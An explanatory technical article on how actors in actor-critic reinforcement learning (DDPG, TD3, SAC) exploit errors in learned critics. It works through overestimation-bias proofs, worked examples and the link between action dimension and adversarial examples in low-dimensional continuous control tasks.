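# Actor exploitation of learned critics in low-dimensional continuous control

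## How does an actor learn from a critic, and what counts as exploiting it?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Actor-critic methods use two neural networks. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from them. Training adjusts the actor's weights to raise that estimate. But the critic's estimates are learned approximations that contain errors, and the actor's update doesn't distinguish accurate high estimates from mistaken ones. The actor can therefore learn to produce actions that the critic overrates.

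The problem resembles adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a trained network misjudge them. Researchers mostly study these on images, where an attacker can adjust thousands of pixel values. Actors that control simulated robots output far fewer numbers, such as one for a pole balanced on a cart or seventeen for a humanoid. It is not obvious in advance whether an actor can mislead a critic by adjusting so few numbers.

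### States, actions and returns

These simulations run in discrete steps. At each step, the state s is a list of numbers that describes the situation, such as joint angles and speeds. The action a is another list of numbers, usually the torques at the robot's joints, and its length is the action dimension d. The simulator then returns a single number, the reward r, and the next state s′. A policy π maps states to actions. Here the policy is the actor network, so a = π(s).

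The return is the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. Discounting also bounds the return when rewards are bounded. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely used set of simulated control tasks with rewards between 0 and 1 in all but one domain. In those domains, the discounted return at γ = 0.99 cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

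The action value Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards. By the Bellman equation, it equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected action value of the next state and the policy's next action. Nobody can write down the true Qπ for these tasks, so the critic, a network Q(s, a), approximates it.

Q-learning, which many Atari-playing programs use, has no separate policy network. It computes the value of every available action and takes the one with the highest value, which works for a joystick with a few positions. With continuous actions, it would need a new search at every step, and dividing the range into discrete settings does not help much. *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt et al., 2015) gives the example of an arm with seven joints, where even three settings per joint make 3⁷ = 2,187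 actions. An actor replaces the search. It is trained by gradient ascent to output actions that the critic values highly, so it approximately maximises the critic's estimates, including the critic's errors.

### One step of DDPG

Lillicrap and colleagues called their algorithm Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG). "Deterministic" means that the actor gives exactly one action for each state. One step of training goes as follows.

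The agent takes the action π(s) plus random noise, which makes it try actions that the actor alone would not choose. It then stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in the replay buffer, a large memory that discards its oldest entries when full.

Next the algorithm draws a random batch of N stored transitions. Consecutive transitions in a simulation are similar, while the usual optimisation methods assume independent samples. Drawing at random from a long history brings the data closer to that assumption. But the stored actions came from earlier versions of the actor, with noise added, so the critic does not necessarily train on the action that the current actor would take. The critic's error on state-action pairs that are rare or absent in the data is called extrapolation error.

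For each transition in the batch the algorithm then forms a training target:

y = r + γQ′(s′, π′(s′))

Only r in the critic's training target comes from the environment. The rest is the critic's own estimate for the next state, and training an estimate towards a target that includes another estimate is called bootstrapping. The primes on Q′ and π′ mark target networks, which are slowly updated copies of the critic and the actor. After an update, each target weight moves a small fraction τ of the way towards the current one, θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) uses τ = 0.005, so each update closes half a per cent of the gap. Without the copies, every change to the critic would immediately change its training target. Lillicrap and colleagues found that they needed copies of both networks to train the critic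 consistently without divergence.

The algorithm then updates the critic's weights to reduce the mean of (y − Q(s, a))² over the batch. It treats y as a constant in this step, although y also depends on the critic through the target copy.

Last comes the actor. For each state in the batch, the critic's gradient with respect to the action, ∇ₐQ, points in the direction in which the critic's value rises fastest. The chain rule then turns that direction into a change of the actor's weights φ:

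∇φJ ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇φπ(s), evaluated at a = π(s)

This expression is the deterministic policy gradient, where J is the policy's expected return. David Silver and colleagues proved in 2014 that it gives the gradient of the policy's actual performance when Q is the true action value. When a learned critic replaces the true action value, the expression only approximates that gradient, hence the ≈ sign, and the guarantee no longer holds.

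The reward r does not appear in the actor's formula, so the actor learns about reward only through the slope of the critic at the actor's own output. That slope is a short vector with d entries. In the Hopper task, the actor controls a one-legged robot with three motors. An actor of the size that Fujimoto and colleagues used (hidden layers of 400 and 300 units) has 126,003 adjustable weights in this task, and for any one state the critic influences all of them through three numbers.

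### How TD3 and SAC differ

Fujimoto and colleagues built Twin Delayed DDPG, or TD3, from the same loop. It trains two critics and uses the smaller of their two estimates in the target (clipped double Q-learning), and it adds a little clipped noise to the action used in the target (target policy smoothing). It also updates the actor and the target networks only once for every two critic updates, so that the critic's error has time to shrink before the actor changes. The actor still learns as before, by climbing the gradient of a single critic, the first of the pair.

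Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2018, uses a random policy. For each of the d numbers in an action, the actor outputs a mean and a spread, and the algorithm draws the action from that distribution. The critic's gradient still reaches the actor because SAC draws a random number ε from a fixed distribution and computes the action as the mean plus the spread times ε, squashed into the permitted range. Since ε does not depend on the actor's weights, the action is a smooth function of them, and ∇ₐQ flows back through the sample to both the mean and the spread. SAC also adds a bonus for randomness (entropy) to the actor's objective, which discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single point. The usual version also takes the smaller of two critics' estimates.

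### Overestimation, exploitation and divergence

People often run these words together, and the evidence is hard to read unless they stay apart.

- Overestimation is a gap: the critic's value for the actor's actions exceeds the return that those actions actually earn.
- Exploitation of the critic is a change in the actor that raises the critic's value through the critic's error and not through higher true return.
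- Divergence is growth of the value estimates without limit, far beyond any return the task allows.

In an invented example with one action dimension, the actor outputs 0.2 in some state, where the true return and the critic's value are both 50. At an output of 0.9, the true return is only 40 but the critic's value is 60, and the critic's value rises steadily between the two outputs. Gradient steps therefore move the actor from 0.2 to 0.9. This is exploitation because the critic's value rises by 10 while the true return falls by 10, leaving an overestimate of 20.

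Now take a different critic, one that is 20 too high for every action alike. It overestimates by the same amount, and the actor has nothing to exploit, because a constant error has no slope. Or take the first critic again and subtract 30 from all its values. The actor makes exactly the same bad move as before, yet the critic's value at the end is 30 for an action worth 40. That is exploitation with underestimation. In symbols, if the critic is the true value plus an error, Q = Qπ + e, then

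∇ₐQ = ∇ₐQπ + ∇ₐe

and what pulls the actor astray is the slope of the error, whatever its level. (A single update can of course follow both terms at once and bring some real improvement along with some illusory improvement.)

A critic can overestimate returns without diverging, for example if its estimates stay 20 too high throughout training. But in a task whose returns cannot exceed 100, an estimate of 1,000 must be wrong, and if it keeps climbing, the critic has diverged. Bootstrapping makes divergence possible because the critic's targets depend on its own estimates.

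"Exploit" describes what gradient ascent does on a surface with errors in it, and doesn't imply that the actor has a purpose. The usage is common. For example, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, describe TD3's added noise as a way to prevent exploitation of the critic's approximation errors. Fujimoto and colleagues similarly warn that a deterministic policy can overfit to narrow peaks in the value estimate.

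Exploiting a critic is different from exploiting errors in the simulator. *dm_control* (2020), the later software paper for the Control Suite, notes that learning agents are very good at discovering and exploiting instabilities in simulated physics. An agent that gains speed from a rounding error in the simulator actually collects the reward, so its critic may be perfectly accurate. The fault is in the simulator, and improving the critic would not remove it.

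### How to measure overestimation

The critic's bias is the difference between its average value estimate and the average return the same policy earns. At intervals during training, Fujimoto and colleagues averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared the result with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes of the current policy, starting from states sampled from the replay buffer. Lillicrap and colleagues had earlier compared the critic's values with returns on test episodes, but only after training. They found the estimates accurate in easy tasks and worse in harder ones.

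For such a comparison to be fair, the returns must use the same discount factor as the critic, which rules out the undiscounted scores in most published learning curves. The rollouts must also follow the current policy, because Qπ changes whenever the actor does. Even then, rollouts without noise don't quite match TD3's critic, which learns the value of a noisy policy because of target smoothing. SAC's critic includes future entropy bonuses in its value estimates, so the returns must include them too.

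The average also hides local errors, because errors of opposite sign cancel across states. A critic with no overall bias can still have steep, false slopes in particular places, and an actor would move toward those places. A positive average bias therefore shows that the critic overestimates, but not that the actor exploits it. Showing exploitation requires further evidence, such as a critic whose value for the actor's actions keeps rising over a stretch of training while measured returns stay flat or fall.

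### Action dimensions of the tasks

Most experiments on this subject use a small number of simulated robots. The most common set, covered in Gymnasium's *MuJoCo* documentation, is named after the physics engine that runs it. The figures below come from Gymnasium's pages for version 5 of the tasks (*Inverted Pendulum*, *Inverted Double Pendulum*, *Reacher*, *Hopper*, *Half Cheetah*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid*), except those for Finger-spin and the dog tasks, which come from the Control Suite. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), which uses 39 Control Suite tasks, gives a second count of state inputs for Finger-spin and the dog tasks.

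| Task | What it is | Action dimension d | Range of each action | State inputs | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | pole on a cart | 1 | −3 to 3 | 4 | Gymnasium |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | two linked poles on a cart | 1 | −1 to 1 | 9 | Gymnasium |
| Reacher | two-jointed arm | 2 | −1 to 1 | 10 | Gymnasium |
| Finger-spin | finger that spins a hinged body | 2 | −1 to 1 | 9 or 12 | *dm_control* |
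| Hopper | one-legged robot | 3 | −1 to 1 | 11 | Gymnasium |
| HalfCheetah | flat two-legged runner | 6 | −1 to 1 | 17 | Gymnasium |
| Walker2d | flat two-legged walker | 6 | −1 to 1 | 17 | Gymnasium |
| Ant | four-legged robot | 8 | −1 to 1 | 105 | Gymnasium |
| Humanoid | two-legged robot with arms | 17 | −0.4 to 0.4 | 348 | Gymnasium |
| Dog tasks | realistic model of a dog | 38 | −1 to 1 | 223 or 227 | *dm_control* |

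EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* page, which documents a separate implementation of the Gymnasium tasks, lists the same action counts and ranges for all of them. The Control Suite has its own Hopper, with four actions, and its own Humanoid, with 21, so a result on "Humanoid" is hard to interpret without knowing which suite it came from. The dog tasks have 38 actions, well above the one to about twenty that people usually mean by "low-dimensional" here.

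Every action in the table is confined to a bounded range. The actors that Fujimoto and colleagues trained end in a tanh function, which maps any number into the interval from −1 to 1, so no gradient step can push an output outside the permitted range. This bound does not limit how wrong the critic may be about actions within the range.

The number of state inputs is separate from d and depends a good deal on what the designers chose to report. Gymnasium's *Ant* has 27 state inputs in version 4 and 105 in version 5, with the same eight action entries in both. Lillicrap and colleagues also trained agents from camera images, using nine layers of 64 by 64 pixels, which makes 36,864 inputs for a robot with the same motors. A critic takes both the state and the action as input, so it can be a function of very many variables even when d is one. The actor directly controls only the d action entries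 and affects the state only through what the simulator does next.

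## Why does following a critic's gradient inflate its values, even with one action dimension?

The oldest explanation of inflated values concerns Q-learning, which has no actor. Its training target is

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

so the target contains the value of whichever next action has the highest estimate. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this maximum can come out too high on average even when the errors in the separate estimates average zero.

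Suppose two actions are each worth 10, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal chance. The larger estimate is 11 three times out of four and 9 otherwise, so it averages 10.5. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but taking the larger one introduces an upward bias, because an action is more likely to supply the value in the target when its estimate is too high.

### The maximum over noisy estimates

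Thrun and Schwartz worked out the size of the effect for n equally good actions whose errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε. The average overestimate in the target is

γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

Leaving γ aside, that is a third of ε with two actions and two thirds of ε with five, and it approaches ε as the number of actions grows. This is an upper limit. If one action is so much better than the others that its error range does not overlap theirs, the maximum always picks that action and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz expected a bias near zero in board games, where few moves are good, and near the upper limit in fine-grained navigation, where many movements are about equally good. Motor control looks more like navigation, since a slightly different torque usually has almost the same value.

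A small bias can matter because the values of neighbouring steps differ so little. For a goal 60 steps away with a reward of 1 and five actions, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that in a worst case Q-learning should fail once the error bound ε exceeds 0.00943, whatever the discount factor. The limit is 0.01886 with two actions and 0.00628 with infinitely many. Going from two actions to infinitely many therefore makes the accuracy requirement only three times stricter, at least for errors of bounded size.

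They also tried several function approximators on a simulated robot with five movements. One of the less successful networks often learned values that were too high by 10 or more, although no value could properly exceed 1. (An error of that size needs many updates, each one feeding inflated values into later targets.)

Thrun and Schwartz acknowledged that real approximation errors are neither independent nor evenly spread. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) dropped both assumptions. They considered m actions of equal true value, with estimation errors that sum to zero and whose mean square C is greater than zero. The highest estimate must then exceed the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With two actions, for example, the errors must be +√C and −√C, so the highest estimate is too high by √C. The bound shrinks as m grows, but van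 Hasselt and colleagues call this an artefact of considering the case with the least overestimation. In their simulations with normally distributed errors, the bias increased with the number of actions.

The errors don't have to be random either. In another of their examples, ten actions have identical true values, and a polynomial approximates each action's value from exact samples at a different set of states. The highest of the ten curves still lies above the true value almost everywhere.

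For continuous actions, Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, write the argument in a form that does not count actions at all. If U(a) is an error that averages zero for every action, then

maxₐ Q(s, a) ≤ E[maxₐ (Q(s, a) + U(a))]

where E is the average over possible errors. One action dimension is therefore very different from one action. Even an actor with one output chooses among infinitely many numbers. A smooth critic has similar errors at neighbouring actions, so they do not amount to infinitely many independent draws, but the inequality doesn't require independence.

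### Why an actor might have escaped the problem

DDPG's target uses the value of the one action that the target actor outputs, not a maximum over actions. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore call the presence of overestimation "less clear" for an actor that learns by gradient steps than for Q-learning.

Some experimental evidence supports the doubt. Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of target in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, using a toy problem with a handful of states. They stored the values in a table and added zero-mean Gaussian noise whenever they computed a target. The values settled above the optimum when the target used the maximum, but the noise had very little effect when the target used an average over the policy's own actions, as in TD3 and SAC.

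But in that experiment the noise in a target was mostly unrelated to the policy's choice of action, because the policy learned from the stored values and the noise was added afterwards. A neural critic's error, by contrast, is in its weights, so the error that steered the actor is still there when the algorithm computes the next target. The slowly updated target copies preserve it for longer.

Kuznetsov and colleagues built a test problem closer to this situation, with one state and one action dimension. They drew a single random reward for each of 50 evenly spaced actions and trained critics on those 50 records for 3,000 iterations. A lucky draw stays in the data throughout training, so the policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, can settle on the action that received it. One action dimension was enough for them to compare ways of correcting the critic's bias.

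*Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) describes the actor as an approximation to the action that maximises the critic. If the actor found that maximum exactly, the target would equal the Q-learning target, and the argument that Q-learning overestimates values would apply unchanged. In practice, the actor takes one small step and the critic then changes, so the actor may never reach a maximum. We therefore need a separate proof to establish whether a single step is enough to cause overestimation.

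### The proof for a single actor update

Fujimoto and colleagues supplied one for the deterministic policy gradient. It compares two updates that start from the same actor weights φ:

φ_approx = φ + (α/Z₁) E[∇φπ(s) · ∇ₐQ(s, a)]

φ_true = φ + (α/Z₂) E[∇φπ(s) · ∇ₐQπ(s, a)]

Both updates take the slopes at a = π(s) and average them over the states the policy visits. The update to φ_approx follows the learned critic Q, while the update to φ_true follows the true action value Qπ, so the second can't be carried out and serves only as a comparison. Z₁ and Z₂ rescale the gradients to length 1, so both updates move the weights by the same distance α. The resulting policies are π_approx and π_true.

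Since φ_approx follows the critic's own gradient, no other step of the same length raises the critic's average value more when α is small enough, and in particular the step to π_true doesn't:

E[Q(s, π_approx(s))] ≥ E[Q(s, π_true(s))]

The same reasoning holds for the true value and its own gradient:

E[Qπ(s, π_true(s))] ≥ E[Qπ(s, π_approx(s))]

These inequalities say nothing yet about whether the critic is above or below the truth. The proof connects them with an assumption, that the critic's average value at the truly improved policy is not too low:

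E[Q(s, π_true(s))] ≥ E[Qπ(s, π_true(s))]

Put together, they form a chain:

E[Q(s, π_approx(s))] ≥ E[Q(s, π_true(s))] ≥ E[Qπ(s, π_true(s))] ≥ E[Qπ(s, π_approx(s))]

The hypothetical policy π_true appears only in the middle of the chain of inequalities. The two ends show that the critic's estimate for the actor's updated policy is at least as high as the true value. Qπ still belongs to the old policy, so "true value" here means the return from taking the new actor's action once and following the old actor afterwards. The estimate and the true value can be equal, for instance when the critic is perfect. If the two gradients are nonzero and point in different directions, the estimate is strictly higher for small steps.

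### Where the number of action dimensions would have to enter

The action dimension d does not appear in this argument. The proof compares directions in the space of the actor's weights, and even an actor with one output can have more than 100,000 weights.

An actor with one output can still change its action more in states where the critic overestimates the benefit. Suppose it visits states A and B equally often and can adjust its action separately in each. The true value rises by 1 per unit of action in both states. The critic's slope is 1.5 in A and 0.5 in B, so its slope errors cancel on average. If the actor increases its action by 0.1 times the critic's slope, the action rises by 0.15 in A and 0.05 in B. The critic's values rise by 0.225 and 0.025, an average of 0.125. The true values rise by 0.15 and 0.05, an average of 0.10. The critic overestimates the average gain by 0.025 because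 the actor moved further in the state where the critic's slope was too steep.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The proof rescales the gradients for convenience, but the deterministic policy gradient as used in DDPG does not. Without rescaling, a critic with exaggerated slopes moves the actor further, so an argument about steps of equal length no longer applies. Rescaling also matters when there is a single state and a single adjustable number. That number can only move up or down, so the two rescaled updates are identical unless the critic's slope has the wrong sign, and when they are identical, the actor's selection adds no inflation.

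The supplement to the paper by Fujimoto and colleagues drops the rescaling but assumes more about the critic. The critic must equal the true value on average, both at the old policy and at every policy along a short stretch towards π_true, so its value rises at the correct rate along that stretch. In the critic's own steepest direction, its value rises at least that fast, while the true value rises no faster than it does towards π_true. The critic's predicted gain is therefore at least as large as the actual gain, and since the critic started out correct, it ends up too high or, at best, exactly right. The example with states A and B meets this condition, because raising both actions equally gives the critic the correct average slope of 1. No trained network will meet it exactly, but the result matters because the overestimation begins from a critic with no average error.

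Neither version quite describes real training. Fujimoto and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step separately, so the actor's weights do not move exactly along the gradient.

The step must be small because the gradient describes the critic's surface only near the starting point. A long step can overshoot a peak, and the critic may then assign π_approx a lower value than π_true. The proof shows that a safe step size exists but not how large it is for a given critic, so the actor learning rate of 0.001 that Fujimoto and colleagues used may or may not be small enough. A small step also produces only a small overestimate. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge this, but they are concerned about the effect of many updates.

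The assumption about the critic's level is the one I would expect to fail first in a modern algorithm.

If the critic's estimate is too low by 1 at the old policy, a small step cannot raise it above the true value, so the theorem's conclusion is false. If the estimate is too high by 1, a small step cannot close the gap, so the conclusion holds for any such step, even a random one. The theorem therefore isolates the actor's contribution to overestimation only when the critic is close to correct on average.

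Critics can also underestimate values. In *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021) compared TD3's value estimates with discounted returns from 1,000 episodes at a time. The estimates began too high and later fell below the returns. The shortfall kept growing in Ant but levelled off in Humanoid. TD3 trains its critics towards the smaller of two estimates, which pushes values down, so the theorem often doesn't apply to it.

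Saglam and colleagues also reuse the small-step argument to infer that the critic the actor follows will rate the new policy at least as highly as the second critic does. That inference needs an assumption about the levels of the two critics' values too, because a gradient can show which nearby policy one critic rates highest but not which critic has the higher values.

### One state and one action

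A parabola shows how the bias arises when the actor has a single number to adjust. Let the true value of action a be −a², so that the best action is 0 and its value is 0. Let the critic's value be

Q(a) = −a² + ga

where g is an error in the slope. The critic is exactly right at a = 0, and the actor starts there, at the best possible action. But the critic's slope at that point is g, when it should be zero. Gradient ascent moves the actor until the critic's slope, −2a + g, reaches zero at a = g/2. There the critic's value is g²/4 and the true value is −g²/4, an overestimate of g²/2.

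With g = 0.4 the actor moves to 0.2, where the critic's value is 0.04 and the true value is −0.04. The overestimate is 0.08. With g = −0.4 the actor moves to −0.2, and the overestimate is again 0.08. The sign of the error makes no difference once the actor has responded to it, although it makes all the difference at an action fixed in advance:

| Action | Critic's error if g = 0.4 | Critic's error if g = −0.4 | Average |
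|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.2 | +0.08 | −0.08 | 0 |
| The actor's choice, g/2 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 |

The critic's error at any action a is g times a. If positive and negative slopes are equally likely, this error averages zero at every fixed a. But the actor's action varies with g and has the same sign, so the error there is positive. For any slope error g with mean zero, the overestimate at the actor's action averages half the variance of g.

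This is the continuous form of the two-action example. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the bias in Q-learning to using the same values both to select an action and to evaluate it, and here the slope error g affects both steps. If a second critic with an independent slope error h evaluated the action g/2 instead, its error would be hg/2, which averages zero because h did not affect the choice of action.

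The critic overestimates the actor's action even before the actor reaches the critic's peak. With g = 0.4 and a step size of 0.1, the first update moves the action to 0.04, where the critic's value is 0.016 too high. The second moves it to 0.072, where the overestimate is 0.0288. With further updates, the overestimate approaches 0.08.

Nor does the actor have to start at the best action. If the true slope at its present action is q and the critic's slope is q + g, a step of size α moves the action by α(q + g) and changes the critic's error by

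αg(q + g) = αgq + αg²

When g averages zero and is unrelated to q, the term αgq averages zero and αg² remains. A single step can still lower the critic's error. With q = 1 and g = −0.4, the actor moves by 0.6α and the error falls by 0.24α, so the critic understates a real improvement. With g = +0.4, the actor moves by 1.4α and the error rises by 0.56α. The average change is positive, at 0.16α, because the actor takes longer steps when g adds to the slope.

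Later papers describe the same process in different terms. In *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025), the policy overexploits regions where the critic wrongly predicts high values. *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (2025) warns that an overly aggressive actor might exploit spurious, large gradients. The gradient description is better for a single update, because the actor can reach an overrated region only if the gradients along its path lead there.

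### Policies that only partly follow the critic

The theorem covers deterministic actors. For random policies of the kind SAC uses, Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, derives an upper limit on the overestimation from one update. Its central quantity, written α̃, measures how weakly the policy responds to the critic. At very large α̃ the policy chooses all actions with equal probability, and smaller values bring it closer to full exploitation of the critic's estimates. A higher learning rate for the actor makes α̃ smaller. If σ² measures the spread of the critic's error at each next action, the average overestimate is at most

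(γ/2α̃) · E[maxₐ′ σ²(s′, a′)]

where E averages over next states. The limit falls to zero as α̃ grows, which fits the parabola: an actor that ignores the critic gives its errors no chance to influence the choice of action. Because this is an upper limit, it cannot show that overestimation must occur. It also assumes that large errors are rare, in a precise sense that normally distributed errors satisfy.

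The parabola produces the bias with a single action dimension, and the number of dimensions, d, does not appear in the formula. Özalp, however, attributes the exploitation of small critic errors to "high-dimensional function approximation". The number of dimensions could change the size of the bias by changing how much slope error the actor can follow.

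## Why might a small number of action dimensions protect a critic?

The actor in the parabola example had one false slope to follow. An actor with seventeen outputs has seventeen, and a single update can follow them all. If each slope adds a little false value, gradient ascent can accumulate much more of it on a humanoid robot than on a pole balanced on a cart, where the total may be too small to matter. This argument comes from research on image classifiers, in which tiny changes to many inputs add up to a large change in the output.

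### Many small slopes

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a linear model, which is just a weighted sum of its inputs, is enough to produce these failures. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

Suppose a model computes w·x, a weighted sum of n inputs, and an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most effective change raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. If m is the average size of a weight, the sum then grows by

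ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

The limit on each input stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the total gain grows in proportion to n.

Goodfellow and colleagues changed each input of a photograph by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so changes of that size could shift a weighted sum of the inputs by about 1,054m, where m is the average absolute weight. With three inputs, the shift would be 0.021m.

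The direction of a change to the input matters as much as its size. Random noise has an average effect of zero on a weighted sum because its contributions cancel. But when each pixel was changed by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a direction set by the sign of its weight, the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. An actor's update is similarly aligned because it follows the critic's gradient.

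The strongest argument for protection is that an actor with three outputs can add up only three effects on the critic's estimate, even though the critic's errors may be as bad as an image classifier's.

### How well does the dependence on dimension hold up?

The proportional growth assumes that the average weight m stays the same as inputs are added. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that it usually doesn't, because standard practice gives units with more inputs smaller starting weights to keep the signal's size steady from layer to layer. With n inputs, the typical weight is proportional to 1/√n, so the gain grows like n/√n = √n.

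Their proof covers a wide class of networks, but only before training. It assumes that the weights are random and uncorrelated with mean zero, and that units pass on half of their inputs regardless of the weights. Training breaks these assumptions, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained networks. When they enlarged small photographs from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, the slopes still grew with √n. Training on adversarial examples weakened this dependence and eventually removed it, but accuracy had begun to fall by then.

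A geometric argument supports a similar conclusion without using slopes. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat images as points in a cube whose sides have length 1. If a class of images spreads evenly through the cube and the classifier assigns at most half the cube to that class, more than 99% of the class's images are either misclassified or within distance 1 of an image that the classifier labels differently. A distance of 1 is tiny in 150,528 dimensions, where the cube's diagonal is 388 long, but in one dimension it is the whole range, so the result has no practical meaning there.

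But the theorem needs classes that are not too concentrated, and Shafahi and colleagues doubt that dimension is the real cause. They proved that replacing each pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of identical pixels does not change the best achievable robustness relative to the size of the image. They also compared enlarged digits with 3,136 inputs against colour photographs with 3,072. The photographs were much easier to attack, which they attribute to the greater complexity of the images.

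Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on real images in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank high-resolution photographs to between 64 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks, each at a single resolution. For the most robust networks, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool them in 90% of cases fell by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than 20 on computer-generated images. They also found that real image classes are far too concentrated for the geometric theorems to apply, and they left open whether geometry or network design explains the trend.

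Their measure averages over pixels, which matters when applying the result to actors. The larger food photographs have 39 times as many inputs, so if the mean squared change falls about sixfold, the total length of the change grows by a factor of about 2.6. The attack then needs a smaller change per pixel but a larger one overall. Whether extra dimensions help an optimiser therefore depends on whether the limit applies to each dimension separately or to the length of the whole step.

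*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) also concludes that the basic assumption of the linear account is false. The output of a ReLU network, a common type, is exactly linear within each of many regions. The paper reports that an image and its adversarial version generally lie in different regions, and that a path in the adversarial direction meets more non-linearity than a path in a random direction. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that slopes predict vulnerability very well. Both findings can be right if the slope changes only slightly from one region to the next. The slope at the starting point is less likely to be a good guide when an actor moves an output across its full range.

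The geometric results don't explain why attacks are so easy to find. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) makes this point and proves that a step along the gradient produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights. An actor can exploit an error only if gradient ascent can reach it, so a rare error that the gradient leads to is more harmful than a common one surrounded by regions where the gradient is near zero.

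### An optimiser that controls only some of the inputs

An actor can change only the action entries of the critic's input, whereas an attacker can normally change every input of an image classifier. The actor is therefore closer to an attacker who can change only some of the inputs.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, restricted attacks on three image classifiers to randomly chosen pixels or random directions. When ε limited the change to each input dimension, success depended on ε multiplied by the share of dimensions the attacker controlled. When ε limited the total length of the change, success depended on ε multiplied by the square root of that share. Success dropped sharply only once the share fell below about 10%.

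Hopper's critic has 11 state inputs and 3 action inputs, so the actor controls 21% of the critic's inputs. The share is 26% in HalfCheetah and 4.7% in Humanoid (17 of 365). If a smaller share meant better protection, Humanoid's critic would be the best protected of the three, even though Humanoid has the most action dimensions.

The rule also shows that an attacker that controls a small share of the inputs can compensate by changing them more. To match an attacker that can change every input, Humanoid's actor would need to change each input it controls by about 21 times as much. Image attacks often change pixels by close to the smallest possible step so that people won't notice. An actor has no such limit. Over the course of training, it can move a torque across its full range, which is 255 of those steps on an 8-bit scale.

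Godfrey and colleagues tested only image classifiers and only random choices of inputs, and they note that well-chosen directions can work better. In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) derive how the success of a restricted attack depends on two things: how closely the available directions line up with the model's gradients, and how far the model's output is from changing sign, relative to its slope. Even one dimension can be enough. For example, a single fixed pattern can fool a classifier on many images. A critic's action inputs are not a random selection either, since the actor can learn only if the critic responds to them.

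### The same sums for a critic

Simple formulas make the argument concrete for a critic. The numbers below are illustrations, and nobody measured them on a trained network.

Suppose a critic's error at action a is gᵀa = g₁a₁ + … + g_d a_d, where every slope gᵢ has size s and may be positive or negative. Each action entry lies between −1 and 1, and the actor starts at zero. If the actor moves every entry to 1 or −1, matching the sign of its slope, the error is s·d. If the actor can only take a step of Euclidean length 1, the step that most increases the error moves each entry by 1/√d, and the error is s√d.

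The parabola example extends to d action dimensions in the same way. If the true value is −(a₁² + … + a_d²) and the critic adds the error gᵀa, the actor moves each entry aᵢ to gᵢ/2, as in the single-action example. Each entry contributes an overestimate of s²/2, so the total is d·s²/2.

Real errors may rise and fall many times across the range. A crude model of this divides the range of each action entry into k stretches and gives every resulting cell an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. There are N = kᵈ cells, and the highest of N such errors is on average at most

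σ√(2 ln N) = σ√(2d ln k)

| Illustration | d = 1 | d = 6 | d = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at a corner, s = 0.4 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 6.80 |
| Error after a step of length 1, s = 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1.65 |
| Overestimate in the quadratic example, s = 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 1.36 |
| Limit on the highest bumpy error, k = 10, σ = 1 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 8.8 |

Every row increases with d, but the last increases slowly. Going from one dimension to seventeen raises the number of cells from 10 to 10¹⁷ but the limit only about fourfold. One dimension already allows an error of up to about two standard deviations on average. In the bumpy model, the actor finds the highest cell anywhere in the box, whereas gradient ascent climbs to a nearby peak. More dimensions may also help gradient ascent, because an actor with one output has to go down to get past a dip in the critic's value, while an actor with two may find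 a way around it.

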